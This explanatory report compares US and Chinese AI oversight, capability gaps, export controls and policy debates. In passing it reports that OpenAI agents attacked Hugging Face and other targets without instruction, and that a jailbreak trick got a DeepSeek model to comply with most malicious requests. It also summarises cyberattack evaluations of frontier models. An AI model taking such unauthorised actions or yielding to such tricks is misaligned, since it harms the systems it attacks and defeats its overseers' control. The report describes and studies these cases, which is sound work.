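# Political systems, accountability and safeguards in the US-China AI competition

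## How AI is overseen in the United States and in China

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government regards the other as its main rival in AI. In the United States, members of Congress, judges, state governments, reporters and the companies that make the systems can all challenge a decision about AI, and the president does not command any of them. In China, the armed forces, the regulators and the companies all answer to the Communist Party. Officials and researchers disagree about how this difference affects the competition, and much of their disagreement is about how each system works in practice.

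### What accountability means

Accountability requires those who hold power to answer for their decisions. The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, who calls the concept elusive, defines it narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as a relationship in which an "actor" must explain and justify its conduct to a "forum". The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

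Accountability requires all of these parts. A ministry that publishes a report has explained itself, but it has not been held to account if nobody may question the report. A committee that can summon an official but cannot act on the answers comes closer, but it still lacks the power to impose consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, the introduction to a scholarly book, includes positive consequences as well as punishments, so an official's promotion can count if it depends on the verdict.

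The forum may be a single person, an agency or, as Bovens points out in *Public Accountability*, the general public. In comparing the US and China, it helps to separate accountability to voters, to other branches of government such as courts and legislatures, and to superiors. Both countries have plenty of accountability to superiors. A Chinese general or regulator who displeases the leadership can lose his post or his liberty. But no voter, court or legislature is in a position to overrule Xi Jinping, who heads the Party, the state and the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces. A US president also stands at the top of a chain of command, but courts can void his orders, Congress can refuse him money, and voters can turn his party out.

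A safeguard is a rule, test, review or technical limit meant to prevent harm from an AI system. A government can impose strict safeguards without being accountable to anyone outside itself, or be fully accountable and choose to have few.

### Who can stop an AI targeting tool

In the US, an office in the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) might want software that scans drone and satellite images, marks likely targets and ranks them for a commander. The office first needs money, which Congress can refuse or grant with conditions, and Congress can also demand reports. It then needs a supplier, and a company can decline the work or insist on terms of use. A losing bidder can challenge the contract in court. Before the software reaches a unit, military testers and lawyers examine it, and Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on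 autonomy in weapons, adds a senior review for some weapons that attack without further human action. The defense secretary or the president can halt the program at any of these points, or push it through over the objections of subordinates.

Once troops use the tool, people outside the chain of command find it harder to stop. The Pentagon's inspector general, who reports to both the secretary and Congress, can investigate and publish findings but cannot cancel a program, and the president can dismiss the inspector general. Reporters can publish what they learn, but much of the subject is secret. Judges rarely rule on how the armed forces fight. The strongest outside checks are therefore Congress's control of funding and the supplier's freedom to refuse to provide the tool, though one supplier's refusal stops it only if no rival will build it.

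In China, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, not the state. When a PLA service or command asks for the same software, departments under the Central Military Commission buy and test it, and the Commission can stop it. Political officers, auditors and discipline inspectors watch the people who run such programs, but they report up the same chain of command. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, votes on defense spending as part of the national budget, which it has never rejected. Chinese law bars administrative courts from hearing cases about acts of national defense, and the Party supervises the newspapers. A company can decline to bid. But military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military development, gives officials a reason to pressure it, and the company would have no independent court to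 turn to.

### Who can stop the release of a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some are closed, meaning the developer keeps the trained parameters private and sells access. Others are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters, run the model and alter it.

In the US, the company that develops a model decides first whether to release it, and its decision is usually final. Its staff test the model, and its managers or board may hold it back. No federal law requires a company to get permission before a release. The White House runs a voluntary review of certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. In August 2026 the review reportedly did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. States can pass their own laws, as California did in 2025.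 Congress could create a licensing system but has not. Courts act after the fact, when someone sues. Press reports can embarrass a company into delaying a release but have no legal force. The president can influence companies indirectly, through means such as export controls and government contracts.

In China, too, the company decides first, but most large companies, including private ones, contain a Party committee. In a private firm, the committee seldom has a formal veto over products, but it gives the Party a channel into management. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of AI services offered to the Chinese public, then requires a security assessment before launch. It can refuse a service or order it withdrawn. The ministries for industry, public security and commerce each have powers over part of the business. The Party leadership has authority over all these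 bodies. The CAC, for example, is also the office of a Party commission that Xi chairs.

China has a regulator with the legal power to block an AI model before its public release, and the US does not. But no one outside the Party's control in China can question the regulator's reasons, or object when the leadership wants a release to go ahead.

### What the two countries compete for

The phrase "AI race" covers both military AI and frontier AI, which are different things. Military AI is any AI the armed forces use, such as drone guidance, image analysis, engine-failure forecasts and the targeting tool above. Much of it runs on small models built for one task, and a country can field it without owning the best general model. Companies build frontier models mainly for civilian customers. The two overlap when a military buys a frontier model, and when a frontier model becomes good enough at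 finding and exploiting software flaws to interest armed forces and intelligence agencies.

Besides military advantage and the most capable models, the two countries compete over adoption, meaning how widely businesses and the public use AI and whose models they use. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, but most of the Chinese companies give away their best models, which have users around the world, including in the US. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), a report on Stanford University's yearly AI Index, puts the US ahead in private investment, at $285.9 billion, and China ahead in publications and robots.

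### How close the models are

The gap between US and Chinese AI is usually measured by how many months ago the best US model performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The comparison only covers models through December 2025.

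In May 2026 Epoch AI published a newer estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The average lag since January 2026 is four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. People often quote this figure as the gap between the countries. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but OpenAI and Google have also published open-weight models, and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its strongest ones closed. The scores also have wide margins of error. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026, and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, but their error ranges overlap.

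Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking skills of AI models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as US models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a US model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from early and mid 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But the comparison models predate two closed US models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight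 models will repeat those jumps.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran a different set of tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated a different lag behind the frontier, of about eight months.

How Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, compares with the best US models depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding, the programming of what a user sees on a screen. The British and American institutes then tested it on cyberattacks. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best US models. On 41 flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of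 a target, while the best US models did so 20 times on average. Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it can attack small and weakly defended systems on its own once someone gives it access.

The most recent figures suggest that Chinese models trail US ones by half a year or more, and that the gap may be growing. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported that the overall gap could widen to nine months because Washington had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and US developers had made their models harder to copy. On a widely used index from the firm Artificial Analysis, the leading US model scored 65 points and the leading Chinese model 47,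 though part of that difference is due to a change the firm had made to its method in the preceding weeks.

Other reports describe near parity. Caixin's summary of the Stanford index gives a performance gap of 2.7 percent, and the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), gives about 3 percent and calls it the lowest on record. These figures conflict less with the estimates in months than they seem to. On Epoch's index, 8 points is about 5 percent of GPT-5.5's score and represents four months of progress, so a gap of a few percent can correspond to a lag that both governments care about.

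### What these figures do not measure

None of these figures covers military AI. No public test compares the PLA's targeting software with the Pentagon's, and the country with better general models does not necessarily have better military data, better-trained operators or more drones.

They also leave out models that companies have not released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that US companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Its author personally estimates that this adds about two months to the US lead. Developers may also tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models was almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, though it concedes that the outside services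 used to run open models in the private tests may have weakened their results.

A lag measured in months also does not show how much of China's progress depends on the US. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, a research group, that the top US companies have about 16 times the computing power of their Chinese rivals, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese companies close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on distillation, and IFP had little evidence to calibrate the figure.

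Capability scores also leave out safeguards. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the testers switched off the protections on the US models, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. In separate tests of safeguards, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models but might resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. However, anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

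### Four views of the competition

Some American officials and investors argue that oversight slows the United States but not China, and that the US lead, which is only months, is too small to allow for oversight. Others, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, want democracies to stay ahead while keeping their safeguards. Anthropic argues for protecting that lead through tighter controls on chip exports. Critics of both positions fear that each side will cut safeguards because it expects the other to gain by cutting them. The Chinese government and many Chinese analysts blame the rivalry on US attempts to hold China back, and say that China regulates AI at home and seeks cooperation abroad.

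These views part on questions that evidence can at least partly settle:

- Does oversight cost the US much time, and does China gain time from having less of it?
- What restrains Chinese companies and the PLA, if nobody outside the Party can sanction them?
- What restrains the US military, and can a company refuse the Pentagon and survive the refusal?
- Has rivalry with China already led Washington to loosen its rules on frontier AI?
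- Could either government tell whether the other was keeping to an agreed limit, and do anything about it if not?

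## The view that oversight slows the United States and not China

The US lead over China in frontier AI is only about half a year or a little more, so a few months of delay could use up much of it. Some American officials, investors and executives conclude that the US cannot afford oversight that its rival does without. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The country that leads in AI will lead in military and economic power.
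2. Oversight costs time, because laws, reviews, lawsuits and refusals by companies all hold up work.
3. China does not pay that cost, because nobody outside the Party can hold up what its leaders want.
4. The US should therefore cut the oversight that China lacks.

Few people who hold this view spell out every step, but Nicolas Chaillan came close. He resigned in 2021 as the US Air Force's first chief software officer and told the Financial Times that the US had no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years. He blamed slow bureaucracy, Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon and long debates over AI ethics. He said Chinese companies had to work with their government and invested heavily without regard to ethics. Chaillan also thought the contest was effectively decided already. That does not fit the lead US models still hold, although that lead does not measure military AI.

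The best support for the first premise comes from hacking, where the best US models took control of browser software that China's Kimi K3 could not take over. A government that has this ability six months before its rival can use those months to find flaws and either repair or exploit them.

### Trump on guardrails and second place

President Trump has made the argument more often than anyone. On September 13, 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether it should. He replied that the US was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but named no rule. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also wanted "some guardrails", provided the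 US kept its edge. That month Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. He said people who spread such fears were playing into the hands of others, possibly including China, in remarks reprinted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

Trump was more open to rules in November. Ross Douthat interviewed him for the CBS program 60 Minutes on the Friday after the midterm elections, in which his party suffered an "extraordinary midterm repudiation" and lost both houses of Congress (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). Trump said the risks of AI were manageable and that if the US did not have the technology, China would. He said "I don't mind guardrails", but he did not want to put the country in "a deep second position" (Business Standard, *Trump says he threatened AI executive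 with arrest over security concerns*). Asked whether he would work with Democrats on AI safety, he answered "Absolutely" (Hindustan Times, *Trump reveals he threatened to jail AI Executive over security concerns*), but he did not say which safeguards he would accept. Until then, he had preferred to let companies police themselves (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

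So Trump accepts safeguards only if they do not make the US lose first place. Whether a safeguard meets that condition depends on how much time it takes and what China does.

Trump has changed his account of China's approach to AI several times. He told Fox News in September that China had no guardrails and that "President Xi is the guardrail", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. Late that month he refused to govern AI jointly with Xi, saying it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Just before Xi's visit to Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). On CBS he again said that China had no guardrails, then added that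 its guardrail was "whatever President Xi says goes". On November 20, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to an NPR report quoted in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

These statements support different conclusions. If China has no guardrails, they never slow it down, but if Xi is the guardrail, China slows down whenever he decides it should. The second description is closer to how China's system works. It also gives the US less reason to cut its own rules, because Xi could agree to slow down in return for something from the US.

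### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known speech against AI regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) quotes him telling the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. Although he did not dismiss every safety concern, he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said the future would belong to those who built power plants and chip factories, not to those who wrung their hands over safety. He also suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to keep out smaller rivals.

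Vance aimed the speech's attack on regulation at Europe, though people often quote the speech as an argument about China. The Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) described it as a rebuke to European efforts. Vance referred to China elsewhere in the speech, mostly without naming it. According to The American Bazaar, he accused "some authoritarian regimes" of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence and surveillance, and promised to block them. That is an argument for protecting American technology, and it would apply however strict American safety rules were.

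Vance made the argument about China three months after his Paris speech, in an interview with Douthat for the New York Times. Asked whether the US could pause AI development if it became dangerous, he said he did not know. If the US paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. This dilemma is real but narrower than what his Paris speech covered, since a pause stops all work and most oversight does not.

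### The China argument in Congress

Company executives were already citing China in arguments about regulation before Trump returned to office. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sorted by theme the testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach found three ideas that technology industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are building it in the service of American values and interests. Leach calls the third idea "AI nationalism".

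Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told the senators to weigh national security and the abuse of AI against "preserving the U.S. lead". Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", which would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values, and wanted AI that strengthened open societies.

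Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia, also used China as a warning, but unlike Trump, he portrayed it as a country with too many rules. He cautioned the senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Either view can be used to argue against regulation, but the claim that oversight doesn't slow China holds only if Gupta was wrong.

Leach is openly critical of the industry and picks out representative passages, so her study shows that witnesses made these arguments, but not how often they did or whether the arguments changed any senator's vote. She also sees a contradiction in calling AI unstoppable yet so fragile that regulation could stall it. The executives could answer that AI may be unstoppable worldwide while the American lead remains easy to lose.

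At the first of those hearings, in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. The argument had moved by May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before a release would be disastrous for US leadership. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired that hearing, went further and said the US could not allow even supposedly benign regulation to choke AI.

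### Fewer rules or faster rules

Like Cruz, several of the groups that praised Vance want fewer rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed his Paris speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a statement of "permissionless innovation", the principle that companies should be free to release products without asking permission first. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called the speech a much-needed shift away from treating AI mainly as a safety problem.

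Others accept the checks but object to how long they take. In 2020 Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief, and two co-authors argued that the Pentagon had to rebuild its testing methods for machine learning, because the existing ones were too slow for software that changes constantly and because troops would not use systems they could not trust. On this view, good testing helps the military field weapons quickly.

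Calls for faster testing are easy to confuse with calls for less testing because both are about speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in November 2025 that an 85 percent solution in soldiers' hands today was better than a perfect one stuck in testing. In his AI strategy of January 2026, he called moving too slowly a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. He was calling for less testing as well as faster testing. Faster tests may still catch the same faults, which could go unnoticed if the tests were skipped.

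Trump favors quick enforcement by the executive branch. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he wrote in September, meaning the Department of Justice. On CBS he said that his administration once heard that the head of a big AI company was "doing something bad with AI" and told that person to expect jail the next morning. The person then "totally changed everything", he said. He named neither the person nor the offense, and his word is the only evidence for the story. If it is accurate, this kind of oversight takes almost no time, but companies have to guess what is forbidden, and courts and Congress have no decision to review.

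### Google and Project Maven

People who think American freedoms help China usually cite Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. The Pentagon started the project in April 2017 to use software to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, which it was collecting faster than analysts could watch. Google supplied some of the software. After the news site Gizmodo revealed this in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter telling the chief executive that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It then published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, though it said it would keep working with the military in other fields.

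Critics were angrier because Google had recently opened an AI research center in Beijing. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in March 2019 that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. The investor Peter Thiel called Google's conduct "seemingly treasonous". Thiel had an interest in the matter as a co-founder of Palantir, a data-analysis company competing for Pentagon work. Google denied working with the Chinese military.

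The project went on without Google, with Palantir and other companies taking over the work. In February 2024 the chief technology officer of a US military command told Bloomberg that Maven's software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion. Google had dropped its promise about weapons that February, and two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI. In December 2025 the Pentagon chose Google's Gemini as the first model on a new AI service for its staff.

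Google's refusal may well have delayed Maven, since the Pentagon lost one of the best computer-vision teams in the world. But the software still reached the battlefield, and the refusal lasted less than seven years. The case is also weak evidence for cutting oversight, because Google left after its employees objected and its managers gave way, not because a law or regulator required it. The government could have kept Google on the project only by forcing a private company to do military work.

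### Where the argument could fail

The conclusion depends on oversight slowing the United States, and a delay before release can do so in two ways. Suppose the US leads by seven months and a new rule holds back every model for two months before release. If developers keep training the next model in the meantime, customers get each model two months late, and the lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. If work on the next model stops during the review, the US loses another two months with every generation, and China catches up by the fourth. Most proposals for testing before release would cause only the first kind of delay. They might even slow China a little, because Chinese companies cannot train on a model's outputs while only its developer can use it.

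The view also assumes that oversight does nothing to improve the product, but some checks clearly do. In 2016 Palantir sued the US Army for planning to develop a new intelligence system without properly considering products already on the market. Palantir won, which held up the Army's program, and in 2019 the Army chose the company's software, a commercial product it had been about to pass over. Testing can also help by finding that a targeting tool mistakes farm trucks for missile launchers before a commander relies on it. Other checks, such as two agencies asking for the same paperwork, only take time. Anyone who wants to cut oversight to gain speed therefore has to show which kind they are cutting.

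Even if oversight caused no delay, the country with the best model might not win. Sebastian Mallaby argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* (2026) that the outcome may depend on which country puts AI to work across its economy. If he is right, public trust becomes more important relative to a few months' lead, and safeguards that make businesses willing to use AI would help the US compete.

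The claim that oversight does not slow China confuses accountability with safeguards. China's leaders face no outside accountability, but the rules that Cruz and Altman argued against in 2025 were mostly safeguards, such as approval before release, which China's regulator can already demand. The argument would hold only if China's regulator were lenient or quick in practice, its companies were free to ignore the regulator, and its armed forces were willing to field AI that they had not properly tested.

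## The view that democracies should lead and keep their safeguards

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees with President Trump that the US must stay ahead of China in AI, but disagrees with him about oversight. Amodei thinks an authoritarian government with the best AI would be dangerous because nobody could hold it to account. A democracy that gave up accountability to stay ahead would therefore lose much of its reason for leading. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the Biden administration also argued in 2024 that democracies should lead.

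### The danger of an authoritarian lead

Amodei laid out his strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay mostly about the diseases and poverty that AI might end. He saw no reason to assume AI would favor democracy, because it makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He therefore called for an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would guard its chip supply, keep advanced chips from its rivals and build AI fast enough to gain a clear lead. It would use that lead to gain military superiority and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that took its side.

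Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes refuse orders. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, warns that powerful AI could do this work instead. It points to Xinjiang, where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Anthropic also considers Chinese models less safe than US ones. It cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model from 2025 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the US models.

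Aschenbrenner puts more weight on military power. In "The free world must prevail", a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he recalls the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 or 30 years routed Iraq's army and lost few soldiers. He expects that AI far more capable than people will do decades of research in a few years, so a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive. That holds only if armies can build and field the new weapons quickly.

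In its October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, the Biden administration told agencies to keep the US ahead, use AI for national security and work toward international rules. A companion framework barred some uses, such as tracking people for exercising their right to free speech or taking humans out of the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also required agencies to assess the risks of other sensitive uses, though officials could waive some of the requirements and the executive branch was largely responsible for overseeing its own compliance.

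Amodei has since taken a similar position. According to The Decoder, he argued in January 2026 that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

### How a lead could buy safety

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a lead as a buffer for democracies. Export controls would slow Chinese progress by denying China chips, and US developers could use some of the months gained to test their models and fix problems while staying ahead. Aschenbrenner wrote of being able to "cash in" part of a lead if safety required it. Anthropic warns that if the two countries are level, companies will feel pressure to release models without careful testing and governments will hesitate to regulate. Researchers have also modeled this pressure on companies formally.

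The US does not yet have a large enough lead to slow down for as long as Amodei wants. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The US lead is only about half a year or a little more. Anthropic hopes that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Amodei accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. His plan therefore ends with an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments too.

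Slowing down may shrink the lead less than it seems to, however, because each step up in capability requires multiplying computing power, as ChinaTalk points out. Suppose every doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months. US companies with 16 times as much as their Chinese rivals are four doublings ahead. If they gave up half their computing power, they would still be three doublings ahead. They would lose a quarter of the 13 months that IFP attributes to computing power, or a little over three months, which is about half of their actual lead.

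Most proposed safeguards would set the US back far less than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that they would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with a tenfold US advantage in computing power. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be badly wrong for testing rules alone to put China ahead.

Competition between companies in the same country is a harder problem. If China is six months behind but OpenAI is only weeks behind, Anthropic cannot spend six months on tests. Amodei wants AI companies in democracies to agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, but he admits that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

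### Chip export controls since 2022

The argument depends on export controls more than on any other policy. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, who had worked on Biden's National Security Council, told senators in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant factor the US could control. In his written testimony, Chhabra (2025) also faulted the Biden administration for acting too slowly. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors.

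The first broad US export controls, in October 2022, barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says one aim of the controls was to "strangle" China's AI and supercomputing industries. It explains that Washington could not target China's military alone, because the policy of military-civil fusion gives the military access to whatever Chinese companies have.

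Chinese companies found ways around the US chip controls. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials underestimated how far a developer could get by linking large numbers of weaker chips, and relied too much on a limit on how fast chips exchange data that manufacturers could easily evade. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made processor well beyond the level where the US had hoped to hold China's chipmakers. The US tightened the controls the following month.

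Trump partly reversed course in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions set in January. Sales to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to US customers, outside laboratories had to test the chips in the US, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff. Amodei compared the policy to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warned that the policy would help China develop better frontier models and would be hard to enforce.

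Beijing kept out many of the chips that Washington had agreed to sell because it wanted companies to buy Chinese processors. About 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to October 25, 2026. On November 17 the company said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

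The day before, the Commerce Department had moved against another route, renting US chips in foreign data centers. BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, said it wanted to stop Chinese companies and others from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. The rule works as follows:

- Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data center needs a license if they know it will give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.
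- The limit applies to each data center, or to several that share work, and it covers access through middlemen.
- Chips already abroad can also come under the rule. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license.
- Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license as well, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on.

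The rule leaves gaps. BIS will review applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), so it can still approve them. A Chinese company can rent fewer than 750 chips at each of several unconnected data centers. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products and videos, although the chips that run them can often be used for other work. And it scraps a Biden-era control on exporting the trained parameters of advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out, though the wider rule containing that control had never been enforced.

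The H200 policy and the new rule also conflict. The chips waiting in Hong Kong would fill 800 data centers to the new limit.

After four years of controls, the US lead is less than one year. Supporters can fairly reply that China would have caught up without them. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei's chips will provide 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites Chinese executives who call the chip shortage a serious handicap. This is good evidence that the controls hurt China, but it does not show that they can extend the lead to the one or two years that Anthropic hopes for.

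### Whether companies have spent the lead on safety

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. No Chinese company had a comparable model at the time. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days rather than months to evaluate its new models. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient.

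A better example is Mythos Preview, a general-purpose Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and combining software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, who could use it to repair their own software. Anthropic says that the developers of Firefox, one of the products involved, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. The company released Claude Fable 5, the first public model of the same class, in June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That gave defenders a head start of about two months. If a Chinese company had already published a similar open-weight model, holding Mythos back would have achieved much less.

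Still, delaying a release, as Anthropic did, is easier than slowing development of the next model. In February the company had withdrawn a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell short. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and OpenAI promised the same, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Evaluators can find problems, but a company may not take the time to fix them.

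Companies have voluntarily used some of the US lead over China for safety, a few months at a time. No US law reserves any of that lead for testing, and a longer lead would not change that.

### Whether accountability makes a country better at AI

Some defenders of accountability say it helps a country compete. When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the 2024 memorandum, he said that safety standards had let early railroads run faster, and that officials are slow to use a system if they doubt its reliability. More broadly, these defenders argue that accountable governments earn public trust, find their mistakes sooner, and attract allies and talent.

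Survey evidence, however, suggests that Americans trust AI less than people in China do. In an Ipsos survey reported in Stanford's AI Index for 2025, 83 percent of respondents in China said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the US. People in China may be more guarded in their answers, and such online surveys reach mainly educated city dwellers there. But a gap that wide makes it hard to claim that accountability has made Americans comfortable with AI.

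The US does better on talent, though its advantage is shrinking. The think tank MacroPolo tracked researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2019 the US employed 59 percent of them and China 11 percent. By 2022 the figures were 42 and 28 percent. Political freedom probably attracts some researchers, but so do high salaries and plentiful chips. The US also benefits from its allies. The Netherlands and Japan make chipmaking machines that China cannot yet replace, and both restricted sales in 2023, though only after heavy US pressure.

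Openness seems to help people find mistakes. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being told to, the research group METR published an investigation, and Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. But learning about a fault is only part of correcting it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, because they act so slowly.

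*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, provides the strongest evidence that AI can thrive without accountability. It examines whether China's efforts to suppress protest helped or hurt its facial recognition industry. It combines 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and official records of new software.

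They found that local governments bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. To test whether the technology reduced protests, they used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that usually brought out protesters had less effect in places that had already bought a lot of the technology. Companies that won contracts produced about 49 percent more software over the next two years, for businesses as well as for the government, and became more likely to export. The researchers found no sign that other companies in the industry suffered.

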